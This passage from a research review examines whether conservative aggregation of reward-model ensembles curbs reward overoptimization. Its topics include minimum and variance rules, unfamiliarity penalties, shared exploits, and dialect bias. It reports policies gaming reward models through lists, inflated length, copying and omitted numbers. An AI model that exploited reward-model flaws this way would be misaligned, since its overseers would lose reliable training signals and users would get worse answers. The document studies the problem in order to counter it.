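The minimum's disadvantage relative to the mean grew with the size of the reward models. For summaries, it went from −0.6 points (a small advantage) to 0.9 and then 1.7. For replies, it went from 1.1 to 1.6 to 2.4. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for the smaller models on summaries, which would make caution more valuable there. Two tasks and three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if it continues, the minimum's disadvantage will grow as reward models improve.

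These figures do not show how much of the minimum's loss comes from marking down disputed good answers and how much comes from its extra noise.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can push a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, so there is more overoptimization for conservative aggregation to prevent. In Coste and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended up considerably worse as a result.

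This is the best evidence that caution can make a system more helpful. A strong KL penalty limits every change to the policy, good or bad. A conservative rule that targets disputed answers lets developers weaken the penalty and keep more of the good changes.

Averaging did not have the same effect. With flipped labels, the mean gave its best final result at a KL coefficient of 0.1, ten times the best value for the conservative rules. With the smallest reward models, the policy trained on the mean beat those trained on single models on only 50.8% of prompts, while the minimum reached 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. With the largest, the mean reached 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. These win rates varied by three to four points across the single models, so each figure is imprecise, but the gaps between the mean and the conservative rules are much wider than in best-of-n.

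Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed about the policy's answers during training. With flipped labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. So the penalty kept the policy away from disputed answers, and judging by the gold score, this helped on average. Neither measurement shows how many of the avoided answers were good.

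Taking the minimum also worked in a version that needs less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model and trained a policy on the lowest of the three scores. They used the same instruction dataset, with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. When they trained on a single score, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-layer version avoided that decline and performed about as well as three separate reward models. But the experiment compares the minimum with a single scorer, not with the mean of the three scores, so the improvement may come from the extra scorers rather than from taking the minimum.

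Ahmed and colleagues used three scorers, saying that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four reward models, and little difference between four and five.

With human preferences, the advantage of conservative aggregation mostly disappears. Eisenstein and colleagues report reinforcement learning results for the mean minus the standard deviation, but not for the minimum. The next table shows the judge's average score for assistant replies when the reward came from pretraining ensembles of the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient constrains the policy less as it optimizes the reward.

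| KL coefficient | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.64 |

At the strongest KL penalty, the choice of rule makes little difference, and five reward models are barely better than one. At the weakest penalty, the single model's policy collapses and the ensembles do much better, but every column is past its peak. The conservative rule drops the most of the three ensemble rules, even though it should help most at this level of optimization.

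In some other settings, the conservative rule scored higher than the mean. With fine-tuning ensembles of the same size and a coefficient of 0.025, it scored 0.24 and the mean scored 0.04. With pretraining ensembles of the largest models and a coefficient of 0.01, it scored 2.69 and the mean scored 2.65. The same coefficient can produce different amounts of KL under different rules, so these gaps do not exactly measure how the choice of rule affects helpfulness.

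### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, most of the improvement in best-of-n comes from having several reward models, so their results there are closer than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about whether conservative rules stop overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more negative answer partly to using human preferences and partly to having looked for exploits that every model in the ensemble rewards.

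Coste and colleagues simulated human disagreement by flipping labels at random, which probably makes conservative aggregation look better than it would with real annotators. Random flips produce errors with no consistent direction, which different reward models can fit differently. The resulting mistakes cause the models to disagree, so a conservative rule can penalize them. Human annotators also have consistent leanings, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. All the reward models can learn to exaggerate such a leaning, and a conservative rule won't penalize it because the models agree.

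The studies also differed in how much they optimized. Drawing 12,500 answers allows a KL of up to 8.4, whereas 64 draws allow 3.2 and 32 draws allow 2.5. The mean had more room to fail in the first study, and the second may have stopped before caution became beneficial. This difference can't explain the reinforcement learning results, because Eisenstein and colleagues optimized those policies far enough for quality to fall.

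Eisenstein and colleagues also point to a difference in training method. They trained a separate policy roughly to completion for each KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues measured KL and reward as a training run progressed. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy taken partway through training may not be the best one available at its KL.

Finally, the judges were related to the reward models in different ways. Coste and colleagues' gold model produced the original labels, so its scores were correct by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was trained on the same human data as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. They found more overoptimization in reinforcement learning when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge.

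Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The results suggest that conservative aggregation is most likely to help when reward models are small, their errors are erratic and optimization is heavy. With large reward models and a few dozen draws, the mean has performed better.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Some newer methods are cautious without comparing reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize answers that look unfamiliar to a single reward model. They do this partly because of cost, writing that organizations typically train only one reward model per domain, which makes ensembles impractical.

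The method has four steps:

- Take the reward model's internal representation of an answer, from one of its middle layers.
- Train a small network to predict that representation, using ordinary answers from the policy.
- For a new answer, measure how far the prediction is from the actual representation. A large error means the answer is unlike those in training.
- Subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

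Yu and colleagues tested this on problems with checkable answers, drawing up to 512 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tried it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixture of other reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | Draws | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
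|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best number | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| | 512 | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Best number | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| | 512 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Best number | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| | 512 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

At 512 draws on GSM8K, adding the penalty raises accuracy by 9.6 points. The gain is 3.3 points over ordinary best-of-n at its best number of draws. Much of the benefit therefore comes from limiting the harm of drawing too many answers, so a developer who already knows when to stop would gain less. On the two harder tests, the reward model was so misleading that choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score.

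There was a small loss at low optimization pressure. Yu and colleagues describe the penalty used alone as "slightly conservative" when there are few draws. Most answers to easier problems are correct anyway, and the penalty mainly filters out answers in the wrong format.

These results depend partly on format, which limits how far they apply to open-ended questions. In one example, the solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. An answer in an unusual form is often wrong by the rules of these tests, but someone asking for a poem or for advice in dialect may want an unusual form.

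Yu and colleagues' mathematical argument for the penalty makes the same assumption explicit. In their simplified model, an answer has familiar and unfamiliar features, and true quality is a weighted sum of the familiar ones only. The reward model weighs the familiar features correctly but also gives weight to the unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds of feature vary independently and follow normal distributions, the score is true quality, with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, plus an independent error, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Measured from the average answer, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of $N$ answers is then

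$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{\sigma_q M_N}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_q^2}}$$

where $M_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ standard normal values, roughly $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ when $N$ is large. A perfect scorer would achieve $\sigma_q M_N$. If quality and error vary equally, ordinary best-of-n gets 71% of that. Yu and colleagues prove that with a suitable penalty the share approaches 100% as $N$ grows.

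The proof works because unfamiliar features never improve an answer in this model, so penalizing them doesn't lower quality. If some of them did improve answers, the penalty would remove those gains along with the errors. The model also doesn't reproduce the decline seen in the experiments.

Whether an answer counts as unfamiliar depends on whether it is compared with the preference data or the starting policy. Barla and colleagues show this with an artificial problem that has three possible answers. The best one made up 93% of the answers in the preference data, so there was plenty of evidence about it, but the starting policy gave it only 0.025% of the time. The method χ²PO, which measures uncertainty by how rare an answer is under the starting policy, discounted the high estimate for this answer and selected a worse one. Barla and colleagues' own method, which measures uncertainty by whether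 models trained on separate parts of the data agree, found the best answer.

Keeping a model close to its starting policy may also lead it to exploit reward models more in later training, according to Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data, using three strengths of the constraint that keeps it near its starting policy. They then trained each version further on the mean score of three reward models and measured its true accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of accumulated reward exploitation rose with the strength of the earlier constraint, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

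The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so a rank correlation on three points can't have the reported p-value below 0.05. The exploitation measure counts only the moments when normalized reward exceeds normalized accuracy, although reward was the lower of the two for most of training. Sahoo and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that stronger restraint makes the policy's output less varied, but their own proof shows the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions. Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence against the minimum rule, since every version trained on the mean.

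### How much caution works best

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, takes a minimum across policies instead of reward models. They compared it with single-policy methods on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the better of two answers to each instruction. Each figure is a win rate against the model before preference training, at the best point in training.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | Preference training plus imitation |
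|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The margins of 4 to 15 points are well above the reported errors of under two points. Ordinary direct preference optimization trains one policy on the preferences without any such caution. Its win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped significantly, while PEPO's rose and stabilized. Like several of the other experiments, this one compares PEPO with single models, so it doesn't separate the benefit of caution from that of using an ensemble.

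Two policies were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. The 7-billion-parameter models got worse with larger ensembles because each policy learned from a smaller share of the data.

Using the strict minimum also makes users wait longer. In its exact form, PEPO drafts an answer with one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the policy least likely to write it. Leaving aside a correction for each policy's baseline, the average number of drafts is one divided by the overlap between the policies. To compute the overlap, take the lowest probability that any policy assigns to each answer and sum these over all answers. The system needs an average of two drafts if the overlap is 0.5 and a hundred if it is 0.01, so users wait longest on prompts where the policies disagree most. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could reply "I do not know" after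 too many rejected drafts, in which case those users would get no answer.

They found the minimum too conservative in practice and tried a milder rule, the mean of the policies' probabilities minus $\eta$ times their standard deviation. Their guarantee holds for $\eta = \sqrt{L-1}$, where $L$ is the number of policies. At that value, the result can never exceed the lowest of the $L$ probabilities. For three policies, $\eta$ would be 1.41, but a value such as 0.1, about a fourteenth as large, worked better. Sampling with this milder rule gave the best win rate of the versions they timed, though a faster approximation offered a better balance of quality and speed.

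Other experiments also favor a moderate setting. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues got their best results by giving the penalty 60–80% of the weight and the reward model the rest. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable strengths of the variance penalty worked about equally well. They count it as an advantage that the minimum has no setting to tune, but this also means that a developer who finds the minimum too strict cannot loosen it without changing the rule.

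### Averages over prompts

All these results are averages, so they cannot show who received better or worse answers. The minimum's largest shortfall against the mean was 24 wins per 1,000 assistant replies. That could happen if the minimum improved 100 answers to common questions and worsened 124 answers to unusual ones. Win rates also don't measure how much worse an answer became.

Coste and colleagues print sample answers to a prompt asking for the closest airport to Seattle. After reinforcement learning, the policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty both named Seattle-Tacoma, the main commercial airport, about 14 miles from downtown. The policy trained on the mean named Boeing Field, which is only about 5 miles away. Boeing Field is correct if the question is taken literally, but most travelers probably want Seattle-Tacoma. All three policies got the distance badly wrong,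 at 43, 70 and 35 miles. A single prompt can't establish a tendency, but this one shows a kind of difference between policies that average scores don't reveal.

Another model judged the answers in all of these comparisons except the mathematics and reasoning tests, and it may make the same errors as the reward models. Suppose a conservative rule replaces good dialect answers with standard ones on 50 of 1,000 prompts. If the judge also undervalues dialect and scores each replacement half a point higher than the original, the average rises by 0.025 points. The experiment would record a small gain in helpfulness, even though 50 people received an answer they liked less.

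## What does disagreement between reward models tell us?

When reward models disagree about an answer, usually at least one of them has scored it wrongly. The disagreement doesn't show which one, or whether its score was too high or too low. Agreement doesn't prove the scores are accurate either, because reward models with similar training often make the same mistakes.

Conservative aggregation relies on disagreement being a good guide to error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which proposes a cautious method for reinforcement learning, explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty sets an upper limit on the reward's error. The direction of the error also matters, because reward models can underrate good answers as well as overrate bad ones, and lowering the reward helps only if the answer was overrated.

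### Four causes of disagreement

Reward models may disagree because an output exploits a flaw that only some of them have. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an off-topic chat reply that one reward model scored favorably despite its low quality. In such a case, it is right to lower the reward.

Reward models may also disagree because an answer is unlike anything in their training data. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries, the 770-million-parameter models had an average accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But as reinforcement learning changed the policy, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Whether this kind of disagreement justifies a lower reward depends on whether unfamiliar answers tend to be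 bad.

Reward models can also disagree because of chance differences in training. Two reward models built from language models that differed only in their random seed picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, even ten scoring layers trained the same way on one shared model disagreed about the same answers on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning. Such disagreement is weak evidence that an answer is bad.

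Reward models may also disagree because the people whose preferences trained them want different things. Suppose one model learned from people who like blunt advice and another from people who like gentle advice. They may give a blunt answer different scores, each correct for its own group. A penalty for disagreement would then lower the score of an answer that some people want, without correcting any error.

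These causes often overlap. Chance differences in training matter most when the data don't determine the right score, which is more likely for unfamiliar text.

### Shared and model-specific error

Afrin and Shihab show mathematically what disagreement can and can't measure. In the simplest version of their argument, the error of reward model $i$ is $e_i = c + u_i$. The shared part $c$ is the same for every model, while $u_i$ belongs to that model alone. All the parts are independent and average zero. With $k$ models and a common zero point, the error of the mean score, $\bar e$, and the expected disagreement, $D$, are

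$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where $D$ is the variance of the $k$ scores. The shared error appears only in the first formula, at full size however many models there are.

The table compares two ensembles of five. Each individual model is equally inaccurate, with an error variance of 1.

| | Mostly shared error | Only model-specific error |
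|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 0.9 | 0 |
| Variance of the model-specific part | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Error variance of the mean score | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The ensemble with mostly shared error has a tenth of the other ensemble's disagreement, but its mean score is less accurate, with a typical error of 0.96 points compared with 0.45. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would deduct an average of 0.04 points from its answers and 0.40 from the other ensemble's, so the ensemble with the more accurate mean would receive the larger penalty.

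Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone don't determine how much error the models share. Suppose five models all give a long answer a score of 2. The answer's quality may be 2, with no error, or 0, with a shared error of 2. The scores are identical either way, so no formula that uses only those scores can distinguish the two cases.

Detecting errors that reward models share requires outside evidence, such as human judgments, exact answers to mathematics problems or a separate AI judge. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An AI judge may therefore be a poor check on questions that have no exact answer.

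They also estimated how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ models are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In their tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5. This estimate can be too low or too high because it treats another AI judge's scores as the true quality. The judge's random errors look like errors that the whole ensemble shares, which lowers the estimate, while any bias the judge shares with the ensemble stays hidden, which raises it.

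### Exploits that every model rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which reinforcement learning had made answers differ sharply from both the starting policy's and the human preference data. They found five, and in each case the models in the ensemble shared the tendency:

- Chat replies increasingly took the form of lists. The share reached about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
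- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied more from the post, with the longest sequence of characters common to both also doubling.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- The share of those factual summaries that contained any numbers fell rapidly.

The last two probably score well because a summary can't misstate a figure it leaves out. A reward model that checks only for factual errors doesn't measure what the reader loses by the omission.

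In the preference data, people only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier case in which a summarizer trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy an article's opening sentences. Its developers blamed annotators who were short of time and used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Any reward model trained on those comparisons could learn the same mistake.

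The policies in these examples trained on the mean of five reward models, so they don't directly test a conservative rule. But if every model adds the same bonus to lists, the minimum, median and mean all rise by that bonus, and the variance doesn't change. With a KL coefficient of 0.25, a shared bonus of 0.6 points would take a policy that starts out writing lists 8% of the time to 49% under any of these rules. If the bonuses range from 0.4 to 0.8 across the models, the minimum still rises by at least 0.4, enough to bring lists to 30%.

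Conservative aggregation may act too late to prevent excessively long answers. Suppose five models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 words. Their scores move apart as an answer grows, but the minimum keeps rising by 0.8 points per 100 words. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, further length starts to lower the penalized score only after 5,000 extra words.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for answers that are hard to classify as good or bad, but they underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Optimization can push a policy toward answers on which all the reward models make the same extrapolation error. Unfamiliar text therefore doesn't always produce disagreement, and the models' scores may be closest on some of the strangest answers.

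Averaging scores across a larger ensemble reduces the effect of chance differences between reward models, but not the effect of a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the effect of chance differences shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models, so going from five models to twenty halves it. A shared error does far more damage when the KL penalty is weak. At a coefficient of 0.25, an error of one point multiplies an answer's odds by 55, and halving the coefficient raises that to about 3,000. The paper's results on ensembles are theoretical, and its experiments don't include ensembles.

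### Biases from pretraining

Reward models inherit some of their shared errors from the language models they are built on, before any training on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

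Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

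Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Two reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. All these tests used one-word answers, so the size of the effect on full replies is uncertain.

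If all the reward models in an ensemble are built on the same language model, they probably share its biases, and shared biases don't cause disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found a related effect even among models of the same design. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others built on the same language model scored that answer higher than those built on a language model trained with a different random seed. The gap persisted in larger models.

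Combining reward models built on different base models reveals their leanings, but a conservative aggregation rule then treats those leanings as errors. Suppose a Llama-based model gives "Freedom" a score of 3 and "Love" a score of 1, a Gemma-based model does the reverse, and both give "Pizza" 1.5. Averaging the scores ties "Freedom" and "Love" for first at 2. Taking the minimum gives each 1 and puts "Pizza" first. Neither model has made a factual mistake, but the minimum favors the answer that neither rates highly.

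### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving ran an early direct test of whether disagreement between reward models tracks their error. Their data were human comparisons of summaries, which are too inconsistent to show exactly how wrong a prediction is. So they first trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset, then used its predictions to label a smaller training set for an ensemble. For each pair of summaries, they measured how much the ensemble's members disagreed and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's.

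The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and peaked at 0.36 with 42 models, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Disagreement also didn't help in choosing which comparisons people should label, since reward models trained on 4,096 comparisons selected for high disagreement were no more accurate than those trained on a random selection.

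Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. The later results on pretraining seeds support this explanation. But the test covered only summaries and small models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and it could not detect mistakes that the ensemble shared with the oracle.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement indicates low quality, which is closer to what a penalty relies on. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so a penalty would have added mostly noise. On answers from a policy trained to exploit one of the reward models, the correlation was −0.70.

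The second figure probably overstates how useful disagreement is in general. The policy was rewarded for keeping one model's score high and pushing the other's down. Among such answers, more disagreement mostly means a lower score from the model that wasn't exploited, so the correlation partly measures how well that model's scores track quality. Still, the contrast is consistent with using caution under heavy optimization, when exploits are common, but not when choosing among a few ordinary answers.

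Other recent work suggests that the usefulness of disagreement depends heavily on the setting:

- *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The size of the model and its starting point affected performance most, and most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.
- *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied models that score each step of a solution. Disagreement within an ensemble complemented a single model's own uncertainty when choosing which examples to label, a more favorable result than Gleave and Irving's.
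- *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested networks that predict how an environment will change. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for actions like those in a normal task and 0.03 for random actions.
- *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested a similar system. The correlation was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead and about 0.2 for predictions 11 to 15 steps ahead.

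The last two results are only suggestive, because they come from world models rather than reward models. But they show the same weakness as the shared exploits. Disagreement predicted error less reliably as the system moved away from familiar situations.

### Disagreement between people

People who compare answers for training data often disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They describe four sources. Annotators may have information that the model lacks, such as the date, judge by different standards, with one looking for helpfulness and another for safety, want different things, or make mistakes. Only mistakes are noise in the ordinary sense, but the other three can look just like noise once a developer pools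 the data.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The other 20% need that information badly. If every user compares an answer that mentions the grant with one that doesn't, the answer that mentions it wins 20% of the time. The result would be the same if every user preferred the answer without it but chose the other by accident 20% of the time.

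A standard reward model trained on this pair scores the grant answer $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points lower. If mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point worse for each high-income student and 20 points better for each low-income student, the average benefit is 3.2 points, but the comparisons record only which answer each student preferred, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of being preferred to another answer. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

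An ensemble may not reveal this conflict. With enough pooled data, every reward model learns the same gap of 1.39 points, even though the students disagree. With less data, the models' estimates can even vary least when people are most divided. Suppose each model learns the gap between two answers from its own 100 comparisons. The standard error of the estimated gap is $1/\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer. That is 0.20 points when people split evenly and 0.46 when 95% agree. Real reward models also learn from other pairs, so the pattern may differ in practice, but low variance between models clearly doesn't show that people agree.

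If each reward model is trained on data from a different group of people, disagreement between the models can reflect differences between those people. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a single model to output a distribution of possible scores for each answer, to estimate how judgments vary with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

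They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies. Some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data didn't label which. They then gave the model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help). The cautious versions ranked replies by the 1% quantile of each reply's predicted scores, a value close to the worst plausible judgment.

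| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

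In the version with fixed scores, using the low quantile reduced the share of harmful choices by more than half and didn't change agreement on helpfulness. In the other version, the reduction was smaller and agreement dropped by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that caution doesn't hurt performance on harmless prompts, although both cautious models were about two points below the standard model trained on the same data. The test measures only average agreement, so it can't show whether the errors fell on particular groups.

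Taking a low quantile worked here because the two standards conflicted over harmful replies, which the stricter standard could then block. When people want different things, the result can depend on where each group's scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. In the college example, suppose every student values the answer without the grant at 0. The answer with the grant is worth −1 to high-income students and 20 to low-income students, so its low quantile is −1 and it loses. If we subtract 20 points from both answers for low-income students only, each student still prefers the same answer. But the low quantile is now −20 without the grant and −1 with it, so the answer with the grant wins.

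## Do speakers of minority dialects bear more of the cost?

Reward models judge text in African American English less accurately than standard American English, and they often give lower scores to replies in the dialect. Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't solve either problem. Taking the lowest score probably makes things worse when only some of the models penalize the dialect. This last point is an inference, because no study appears to have compared aggregation rules by dialect or measured how much an ensemble's scores vary for dialect replies.

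Most research on reward models and dialect concerns African American English, which has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. "She be working late", for example, means that she regularly works late. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak the dialect.

### Evidence from 17 reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, ran the most detailed test. They took RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply, and removed the programming questions. They then used software to translate the prompts and replies in the remaining 1,843 examples into African American English. One set of rules changes the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?". Another changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

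All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often when the text was in African American English. Accuracy fell from about 78% to 74% on average, and by 7 points at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Mire and colleagues suggest that one cause is the small amount of text in the dialect in preference data.

Some of the errors made replies less safe, and others made them less helpful. For the question about the iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in standard English but the reply "1234" in dialect. For the question about where to euthanize a sick dog, another model preferred a flat refusal in dialect, though in standard English it preferred a sympathetic reply that recommended a vet.

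The researchers also compared each reply's score with that of its dialect version. They report effect sizes, which are the average gap between the two scores divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive number means the reward model scored standard English higher on average.

| Replies | Range across the 17 models | Average |
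|---|---|---|
| Translated, all | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Translated, after a standard prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Translated, after a dialect prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Human-written, no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 |

On translated text, every model preferred standard English. The results for dialect prompts matter most for aggregation because they compare two replies to the same prompt. The preference was almost as strong after dialect prompts as after standard ones, so a policy trained on any of these models would tend to learn to answer dialect in standard English.

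The result was very different for the human-written text, which was 2,365 passages in African American English, mostly tweets, each paired with a standard version that a person had written. Nine reward models scored the dialect versions significantly higher, six scored the standard versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to rate how closely each text resembled African American English, then correlated these ratings with the rewards. On the human-written text, nine of the 17 correlations were negative, meaning that the reward fell as the resemblance increased. On the translated text, 11 were significantly negative and five were positive. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison because the texts also differ in topic.

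Neither dataset contains natural dialect replies to real questions, which are what a chatbot would have to write. Speakers of the dialect gave the pronunciation rules an average of 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated reply offers to look at test results if the user will "uploat" them. A reward model may treat a spelling like that as a typing error, so part of the penalty on translated text may have nothing to do with dialect. The human-written text avoids this problem but has no prompts, so the researchers scored each passage as a reply to a blank prompt. They acknowledge that the effect on the scores is unclear.

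### A smaller and less stable bias

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found much smaller effects. It used reasoning problems written in both standard and African American English and paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer, so only the dialect of the question varied.

Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores to the standard English and dialect versions, but which version they favored depended on the task. On average, the models favored standard English by 0.43 points for algorithm problems and a negligible 0.04 points for mathematics, and dialect by 0.08 points for logic and 0.14 points for planning. No effect size exceeded 0.25. The preference also varied with the model's training. Among reward models from the research institute AI2, one built on a base version of Llama favored standard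 English by 0.41 points, while one built on the instruction-trained version favored dialect by 0.19 points.

Yang then used the reward models to score single words and word fragments as answers to Christian and colleagues' question about "the greatest thing ever". Those that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those that appeared only in standard texts, such as "regardless". The reward models therefore don't seem to penalize dialect words as such.

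The lack of a real prompt may help explain the mixed results on human-written text. Neither Yang's words nor the tweets in the earlier study had one, and the consistent penalty disappeared in both cases. Reward models may penalize dialect mainly in a chatbot's reply to a question. The poor spelling of the translated replies is another possible explanation, and the existing data can't separate the two.

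The studies are compatible because Mire and colleagues varied the reply, while Yang varied the question. Only a bias against certain replies directly changes which reply ranks highest. If a reward model takes half a point off every reply to a question written in dialect, it still ranks those replies in the same order.

### How the aggregation rule changes the harm

If every reward model in an ensemble scores a reply half a point lower because it is in dialect, the reply loses half a point under any of the aggregation rules. Conservative aggregation then neither increases nor reduces the penalty. The results on translated text mostly fit this pattern, since all 17 models were biased in the same direction.

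If some models favor dialect and others penalize it, the biases roughly cancel in the mean, but the minimum follows the model that penalizes dialect most. The results on human-written text look more like this mixed case.

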